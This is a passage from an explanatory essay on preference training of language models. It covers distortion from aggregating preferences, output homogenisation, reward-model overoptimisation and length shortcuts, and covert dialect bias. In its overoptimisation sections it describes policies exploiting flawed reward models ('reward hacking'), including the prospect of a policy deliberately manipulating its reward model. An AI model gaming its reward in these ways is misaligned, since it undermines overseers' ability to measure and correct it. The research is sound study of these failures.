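So far, everyone has always chosen the answer that is better for them. Real people are less consistent when the difference is small, so their choices give some information about how strongly they prefer an answer. If each person in the first example follows their own Bradley-Terry model, those who gain 1 unit from A choose it 73% of the time, while the others almost always choose B. B then wins 56% of the comparisons, so RLHF favours B, which has the greater average benefit. But if people choose more consistently, so that the first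 group picks A more than five times in six, A wins again despite its smaller average benefit.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this kind of choice model to measure how badly the average user can fare. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and s is how steeply choices respond to differences in benefit (written β in the paper, but unrelated to the KL weight). A method's distortion is the best average benefit any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 5 means users might get only a fifth of the achievable average benefit.

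Some distortion is unavoidable. When each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2)·(1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 unless s is small. At s = 5, a person with the strongest possible preference chooses accordingly 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. No method can then promise more than about 40% of the achievable benefit. The cause is the flattening of the Bradley-Terry curve: a preference twice as strong does not win twice as large a lead in the comparisons, so many mild preferences can hide a few strong ones.

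| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s when s is large; at most about s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee without giving each answer a single score. It trains the policy to do as well as possible in comparisons against the strongest opponent within the drift limit. The policy with the greatest average benefit is one possible opponent, so the trained policy must at least tie with it. This limits how much worse the trained policy can be for the average user.

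The exponential loss under RLHF comes from scoring answers mainly against an option that the policy can hardly use. In an example with s = 10 and three answers, C is worth 1 to almost everyone, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0. For one person in 5,000, B is worth 1 and the others nothing. Against C, A wins about 2.2 comparisons in 10,000 and B wins about 2.5, because B's few supporters choose it so reliably. If nearly all the comparisons are against C, the reward model scores B above A. If the reference model also almost never gives C, the drift limit prevents the policy from moving to C. Training on the single score then favours B over A, overriding the majority, although A's average benefit is 500 times as large.

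Ordinary training may avoid the worst of this, because the example needs evaluators to compare answers that the reference model rarely gives, and developers often draw both answers from that model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can become when both answers come from the reference model, apart from the table's bound for training with no limit on drift.

Low distortion protects the average user but does not necessarily protect minorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a population split almost evenly between two answers. With no penalty on drift, both RLHF and Nash learning give the slightly more popular answer every time.

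### Whose views and dialects models serve

The early measurements fit this picture, although they concern models that developers have since replaced. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) applied opinion research methods to language models and found that those then recently trained on human feedback, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups, for instance with more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that preference training created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries. But preference training also improved performance in several languages, so its effects on users outside the dominant group were mixed. How models judge speakers of African American Language is a separate question from how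 well they serve those speakers.

Neither result shows that a single reward score was the cause, since the choice of evaluators and prompts also matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) later tested the scores themselves, using judgements from 25 people on each item and open-ended requests such as writing a motto or a metaphor. Reward models and AI judges predicted human ratings less well where people's preferences diverged, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

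Changing who gives the feedback may not be enough, because evaluators can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, argues that standard ways of collecting comparisons cannot teach a model certain preferences. If the candidate answers are too alike, the choices of even a perfectly representative group of evaluators will reveal little about how their preferences differ.

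### Fewer different answers

Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar models' answers are. They asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and compared numerical representations of the answers, with 1 as the maximum similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

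Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenge the 0.8 threshold because two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas exceeded the threshold. Pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains, but neither study compared the models with people answering the same questions. In the newer study, 15 more recent models used the river in 80.5% of their metaphors for time. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the models could still produce at least some of the alternatives. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found similar homogeneity in 23 models across 13 languages.

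Preference training seems to be only partly responsible. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows two versions of the open model Olmo 3 from the same base model through each stage of training. The figures show changes in the variety of meaning in the models' answers, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
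|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety from both Instruct and Think. DPO had a larger effect on Instruct, perhaps because Think had little variety left to lose. Some of the reduction was desirable, since training removed wrong answers. On a set of short programming problems, the loss of variety was only 38% as large when the researchers counted only correct programs.

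Fortier, Chen and West (2026) conclude in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a model's favourite answers probably come from pretraining, and that later stages of training reveal and amplify them. They fine-tuned a base model on a small dataset with 30 metaphors, none of them about time, and it still came to favour one comparison for time. When they added an example comparing time to a sandwich, the model continued to call time a river in 48% of its answers. It learned the new comparison only after several repetitions of the example.

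Other findings link the loss of variety more directly to preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that evaluators favour more typical text even when the alternatives are equally correct, but also reports that fine-tuned models can be too varied for their target. The most damaging training stage therefore seems to depend on the model and its data. RLHF could amplify even a slight preference for typical text, as it does agreement with the user.

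A model can repeat the same metaphors and still express a range of opinions. The closest evidence on opinions comes from prompts in PRISM, the dataset that supplied the earlier question about South Africa's president. On these prompts, Think's answers lost 78% of their variety but still often contradicted one another, which might reflect different viewpoints or incoherence. Instruct's answers converged in both wording and position.

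### Remedies and the values they choose

PRISM lets researchers see who disagreed and roughly how strongly, information that ordinary comparisons discard. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, and its 1,500 participants include samples matched to the British and American censuses. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants from 75 countries rated answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100.

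Even so, one person's score of 80 may mean the same as another's 60, and all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. Using a census sample is also a choice to represent groups in proportion to their size, which leaves small groups easy to outvote. The data can inform the choice of a rule for combining preferences but can't settle it. The main candidate rules give very different results in the first worked example.

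| Rule | How often the model gives A | Average benefit to the 60% | Average benefit to the 40% | Average benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, β = 0.1 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Greatest average benefit | 0% | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Match the split in opinion | 60% | 0.6 | 4 | 1.96 |
| Max-min | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Personal answers | A to the 60%, B to the 40% | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

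Maximising average benefit allows one person's gain to make up for another's loss. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single policy maximises average benefit across different types of user if it follows their average reward. Learning that average requires information about the evaluators, though even a little helps. Under this rule, the majority gets nothing in this example, and a group with very intense preferences could dominate in other cases.

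Max-min training puts the worst-served group first. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns several reward models from the comparisons and then maximises the lowest of the resulting rewards. In the example, this gives A 91% of the time, because the majority can gain at most 1 and the share of A rises until both groups benefit equally. The minority still does far better than under ordinary RLHF, but the average benefit is well below 4.

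The max-min result depends heavily on how the developer compares the groups' scores. If each group's benefits ran from 0 to 1, the rule would give A half the time, however small the minority. Preference comparisons cannot settle which group is worst off, because they determine only the differences between a group's scores. *MPO* (2025) adds that training can be unstable and that several reward models are expensive. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance, and offers an adjustable compromise between the two. Where to set that compromise is again a choice about values.

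Using several reward functions can also represent the split in opinion without prioritising any group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions in which the share that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. The method needs no group labels, and the number of functions required grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted average error. Each function is then used to train a separate policy. If the system picks one of these policies at random for each conversation, minority views appear in proportion to the share of people who hold them, but an individual user may well get an answer suited to someone else.

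Personalisation avoids this mismatch and has the highest average in the table. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), current methods estimate a person's reward from a handful of preferences by treating it as a mixture of components that many people share. But giving people what they prefer also brings back sycophancy and the targeting of susceptible users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* explicitly does not recommend steering models towards every preference. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and calls for a minimum standard that no preference can override, accepting that this excludes many preferences people really have.

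Someone has to set that standard and decide which people count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any claim to represent diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success, because a model can match the overall distribution of opinion while misrepresenting particular groups. Sometimes a single answer can avoid the conflict by covering several reasonable views or needs. The admissions chatbot could mention the Pell Grant in one sentence, which would add a few seconds of reading for most users. This approach doesn't work when a model has to accept or reject an applicant.

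## What happens when a flawed reward model is optimised hard

The problems described so far would arise even if the reward model predicted evaluators' choices perfectly. Real reward models also make mistakes, which may do little harm on ordinary answers. But training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

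Suppose a reward model gives all of a reference model's answers to a prompt about the right score, except for one bad answer that scores 3 points above the rest. The reference model gives that answer once in a thousand attempts. Only about one random pair in 500 contains it, so the error would barely lower the reward model's accuracy on a test of random pairs. With the same reward model, how often the bad answer appears depends on the strength of the optimisation. Training with a KL penalty of β = 1 raises its share to 2%, with β = 0.5 to 29%, and with β = 0.25 to 99%. Best-of-N returns it 1.6% of the time with 16 answers and 63% with a thousand.

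Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Answer length as a shortcut

A reward model can be right fairly often by relying on features that only tend to accompany quality, such as agreement with the user or length. Longer answers often contain more information, so evaluators have good reason to favour them somewhat.

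Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced this preference through every stage of RLHF, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, the better one when instructed to be helpful and the worse one when instructed to be unhelpful.

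| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Correlation of length and reward | Average length before → after RLHF, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The comparisons showed only a mild preference for longer answers, especially on WebGPT, but the reward models' scores came to correlate strongly with length. The researchers tracked the gap between the scores for the two answers in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. When it made a confident prediction, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. The reward model seems to have learned a rule about length from a small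 number of easy examples and applied it to everything else.

For the last column, the researchers grouped answers whose lengths differed by no more than 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each group. On WebGPT, almost all the gain came from moving to longer answers. The 2% is a rough estimate because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

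Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with one that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favoured length, but that cannot fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than the length reward did, yet these won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target. Part of the gain may therefore have been real, but a learned reward model that does no better than a length target has learned very little about quality.

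These are small models from 2023, and reward models have changed since. Many developers now use AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing. According to *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), formatting can mislead these judges in much the same way. The paper gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but gives the reply's bulleted list as its reason. The mistake doesn't change the choice here, but a policy trained under such a judge could learn to write more lists instead of more sympathetic replies.

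### A gold reward model in place of people

To find the point where training starts to do harm, researchers have to know the true quality of the answers at every stage, and collecting enough human judgements for this is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

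The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gain in gold score was close to

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors overtake the improvement. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

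Larger proxies had a smaller b, so training could go further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, while using 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A larger policy (6 billion parameters) started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

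### Finding the peak

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-N is d − 0.25d², measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The gain is largest where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero, which is at d = 2. There the gain is 1 and the KL divergence, d², is 4 nats. For best-of-N the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 148 answers.

The gain is 0.90 with 16 answers, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000, and it falls to zero by about 24 million. A developer who drew 60,000 answers would do worse than one who drew 16, even though the proxy score would be higher.

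For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and its value there is b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. The gain falls to zero at 55 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method can be quite wrong for the other.

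Optimising an imperfect proxy does not have to make true quality peak and then decline. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. Choosing higher-scoring answers keeps improving quality, at half the rate the score rises, though this can change if extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to training moving the policy towards answers unlike those in the comparisons, where a rule such as "longer is better" may no longer hold.

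### What the gold model leaves out

This experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct, so it can't detect the gold model's own mistakes. One test riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the one that scored highest on one proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Of a hundred, the highest-scoring was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, which is an ordinary case of overoptimisation. Of 30,000, it was a sentence calling a pothole a structural vulnerability that lets in water. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer, "A sponge".

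Human evaluators also make mistakes, such as accepting a persuasive wrong answer. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment does not capture the resulting gap between people's labels and what people want. It also does not capture a policy deliberately manipulating its reward model, because the models were too weak to do that. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may follow a gold model more closely than it would follow human judgements. These limitations suggest that the measured curves could understate the problem in real use.

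*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends the method to much larger models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of the paper's theory, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 500 times as many comparisons raise the upper limit on the gain by only 37%. Ten times as many justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

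The fit was excellent, and it held up when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the change is slow. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy, but selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already generated. They have not yet extended the work to human preferences.

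### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the result?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answers whose ranking is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works. In most of its benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers also used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and programming, a method called best-of-N. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-N.

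A reward model's benchmark score was a poor guide to how well it would work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A very low benchmark score did suggest that the result would be poor. But suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about level with a comparable DPO model, which averaged 60.3 on the tasks. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced no improvement. These usually came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts.

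A likely reason is that during policy training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the benchmark's prompts or answers differ substantially from those in policy training. Best-of-16 stays close to the starting model, so the reward model scores few unusual answers, whereas reinforcement learning can move the policy far from that model.

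Lai and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between two AI judges whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy kept improving across general, scientific, programming and instruction-following tasks under one judge, but its performance collapsed under the other.

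The two judges did differ in the reasons they gave. Lai and colleagues counted how often a judge gave the right verdict but an explanation that missed the point, as with the bulleted list. This happened in 37% to 62% of correct verdicts from the judge that led to collapse, and in 20% to 40% of those from the other. Across the judges they tested, accuracy alone had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, while a measure that required both a correct verdict and a sound explanation had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

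The second set of figures is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a small number of related judges, including those the researchers trained themselves. On one benchmark, all the judges were between 73% and 76% accurate, and scores that vary so little can hardly predict anything. Another AI model also wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided which ones matched. The comparison does establish that two judges can look equally good on the usual tests and have opposite effects in training.

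Overoptimisation does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a human-written one, so this curve also depends on an AI judge.

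### Length corrections and better judges

The most direct remedy is to remove the link between length and preference from the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The results differed widely across three datasets. On Stack, the average answer after RLHF shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and AI judges preferred the new answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the judges preferred the new answers just 44% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so there seems to have been little else in those comparisons for the model to learn.

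Changing how the policy was trained also helped only partly. Rescaling the rewards cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and they still won 49% of the time against answers from ordinary RLHF. Length penalties often stopped the reward from rising at all. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction for DPO changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but did not relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A model prevented from exploiting length can still exploit other shortcuts.

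Lai and colleagues tried to correct the judge's reasons instead of one feature. When they rewarded a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound explanations also rose, from 40% to 47%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the explanation were right lowered that share to 29%. Policies trained with the second judge averaged 61.7 over eight tests, compared with 59.4 with the first and 53.9 before training. The gain is useful, but the method relies on a stronger model to supply the reasons.

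### Ensembles and shared errors

Another remedy is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which this reduced overoptimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The earlier example with normally distributed errors shows why. With one reward model, an answer that scores 2 points above average is truly 1 point better. If five models make independent errors, the same score averaged across them indicates a true advantage of 1.67 points, and with enough models the advantage approaches the full 2. But if half of the error variance is common to all the models, five models raise the true advantage only to 1.25, and no number of models can raise it above 1.33.

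Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same base model, are likely to share much of their error. If longer answers win 56% of the comparisons, every model in an ensemble can learn to favour length. Taking the lowest score does not help when all the scores are too high.

### Early stopping and fresh comparisons

Early stopping leaves the flawed proxy in place and ends training near the peak of the gold score. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

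Training only has to stop roughly at the peak to achieve most of the possible gain. By the reinforcement learning formula, whatever the values of a and b, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence loses 5% of that gain, and stopping at double loses 8%. For best-of-N, the losses are 9% and 17%. But someone has to know roughly where the peak is, and the proxy's score can't be used to find it because it keeps rising past the peak. The successful policies in the study by Malik and colleagues depended on this knowledge, because the researchers tested several checkpoints of each policy and reported the best one.

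Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the cause of the decline, because evaluators judge the new kinds of answer that the policy has begun to write and the developer retrains the reward model on their choices. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that covering the same total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, would increase the gain by b·d·log k. In the example with a peak of 1.36, four steps would raise the gain at that distance to 3.24.

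That prediction is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and relies on the formula at short distances, where the formula is least reliable. Taken literally, it implies that improvement continues without limit as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they left the experiment to others. Fresh comparisons also do not remove the evaluators' own biases.

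All of these remedies need a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. Without one, even a clear warning sign is ambiguous, since answers that double in length may be padded or may be more informative. Ulurmak and Kurban argue more generally that the symptoms of a Goodhart effect cannot by themselves identify its mechanism. The measure also has to cover the property of interest, because different properties can peak at different times. When Lai and colleagues trained a policy under an 8-billion-parameter judge rewarded only for correct verdicts, the policy's score on one test of general helpfulness rose from 72.8 to 84.3, while its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 67.6 to 58.3. A developer tracking only helpfulness would have had no reason to stop training, and a decline in fairness could be missed in the same way.

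## Why overt racial bias can fall while covert bias remains or grows

Preference training works best on faults that evaluators can see, and overt racial bias is usually one of them. Few evaluators would choose an answer that calls Black people lazy, so training makes such answers rare. Covert bias is much harder to spot because it appears through indirect cues. Suppose a model suggests kitchen work to someone who writes in a Black American dialect, and office work to someone who says the same things in standard English. Either suggestion looks reasonable by itself, and evaluators do not see the two side by side.

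Most research on covert racial bias in language models compares African American Language with mainstream English, the variety that Americans usually treat as standard. African American Language, which some studies call African American English, is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Dialect can affect both how a reward model scores answers and how the finished model judges people.

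### Reward models and dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They used automatic rules to translate all three texts into African American Language. The rules should preserve meaning, so the better answer should remain better.

All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation into African American Language, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. This is a modest addition to their existing errors, since their accuracy in mainstream English ranged from 70% to 89%, but the extra errors fall on speakers of one dialect, and some concern safety. One reward model favoured a refusal for the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but an answer that supplied a PIN for "What my partner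 iPhone PIN?" Another became too strict. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, it favoured a sympathetic reply in mainstream English but a flat refusal in African American Language.

Whether reward models score the dialect lower in general is less clear. On the machine-translated texts, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Each dataset has a weakness that might explain its result. Speakers who checked some of the translation rules rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may have given it lower scores because it was awkward. The human-written texts were mostly social media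 posts with no prompt, and reward models don't normally score text like that.

Mire and colleagues also gave the reward models prompts in African American Language, with answers in both that dialect and mainstream English. All 17 scored the mainstream answer higher, so training with them would steer conversations towards mainstream English. Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is a fault on any view, but the right dialect for a reply depends on what the speakers prefer.

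### Comparing scores between users

Reward models can also score answers differently for different kinds of user. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, point out that swapping a name or a pronoun in a prompt cannot detect unfairness between people who ask different questions. They found no public set of prompts labelled by users' demographic groups, so they used academic disciplines as a substitute, with 2,000 papers from each of eight disciplines. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the reward models scored the paper's real abstract as the answer. All eight reward models gave significantly different average scores across the disciplines, and in every model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed.

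In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models score answers differently when given a description of the user's state of mind. Three reward models scored each of GPT-4o's answers to 127 questions under seven conditions, one with no information about the user and six with different psychological descriptions. When the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, one model scored the same answers 0.76 standard deviations higher than with no description, while the other two scored them 1.08 and 1.12 lower. Harry and colleagues conclude that a developer's choice of reward model would unintentionally determine whether training gives vulnerable users more or less priority.

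That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt affect training, and here the prompt includes the description of the user. A reward model could therefore score every answer to a distressed user 10 points lower and still produce the same policy. The lower scores would matter if a developer used them to compare prompts, for example by discarding every conversation below a fixed score.

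The results from Song and colleagues have the same limitation. They also depend on the assumption that abstracts from different disciplines are equally good, and they are not direct evidence about race. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues is more informative about training because it compares two answers to the same prompt.

### How evaluators without racial bias can leave a gap

The formula for the ideal policy shows how training affects a gap that evaluators cannot see. Suppose a model recommends a senior post to 1% of applicants who write in mainstream English, and to 0.5% of equally qualified applicants who write in African American Language. In 60% of comparisons, evaluators prefer the answer that recommends the senior post, whatever the applicant's dialect. As in the sycophancy example, training with β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of that recommendation by about 58, which raises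 the two rates to 37% and 22%.

The gap grows from half a percentage point to about 14 points, even though the evaluators treated both dialects alike. Both groups' odds grow by the same factor, so the first group's odds are still about twice the second's. If the two rates had started at 60% and 40%, the same training would have raised both above 97% and almost closed the gap. So preference training can widen or narrow a covert disparity even when the reward has no racial bias.

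RLHF affects overt bias differently because evaluators can compare a biased answer with a better one on the same prompt. If they reject the biased answer 95% of the time, training with β = 1 divides its odds by 19. To correct the covert gap in the same way, evaluators would have to favour recommending senior posts more strongly for one dialect than for the other, but no evaluator who sees a single application would know to do this. Another possibility is to train the reward model with a fairness constraint.

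### What a dialect suggests to a model

The disparity in the example most likely comes from the text that models learn from before preference training. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) note in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that web text contains stereotypes about the dialect, including mocking imitations of it. Ordinary writing by the dialect's speakers may be much scarcer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American Language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, because filters remove a disproportionate share of it.

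Hofmann and colleagues measured the resulting associations by adapting the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to two dialects or languages and judge the speakers. Their version, matched-guise probing, places a text in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and records the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. They then repeat this with a text in the other dialect. One such pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". For texts with matching meanings, the association between a trait and African American Language is the average over all pairs of

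log(p(trait | African American Language text) / p(trait | mainstream text)).

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the text in African American Language and 0.1% after the text in mainstream English, that pair scores log 2, or 0.69. A positive average score links the trait with African American Language. The prompts never mention race. The researchers used 2,019 tweets with translations into mainstream English, and also tweets in the two dialects that differed in content, as they would in real life.

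The researchers tested 12 versions of five older language models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from studies in 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students described ethnic groups, with a follow-up in 2012. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African American English were more negative than those the students of any period had chosen for African Americans. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant", but their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative, such as "lazy".

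The historical comparison is striking, but the students answered direct questions about a group, while the models' covert associations came from an indirect test. A similar test might have found harsher attitudes among the students too. The contrast between overt and covert bias within each model is firmer evidence. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not adequately explain the results.

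The associations also affected hypothetical decisions. When the researchers had the models match occupations to the texts' writers, the models linked African American Language least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs they linked with it most. Less prestigious jobs generally had stronger links, although the strength of the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction 68.7% of the time for African American Language and 62.1% for mainstream English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they favoured the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American Language and 22.8% for mainstream English.

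Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained with human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the covert stereotypes rose from −1.15 to −1.03 and their strength also rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes models trained with human feedback as more covertly prejudiced. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that the gap between overt and covert stereotypes widened, because the overt ones became more favourable and the covert ones did not change significantly. The two commercial models may also differ in more than human feedback.

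### Dialect tests on newer models

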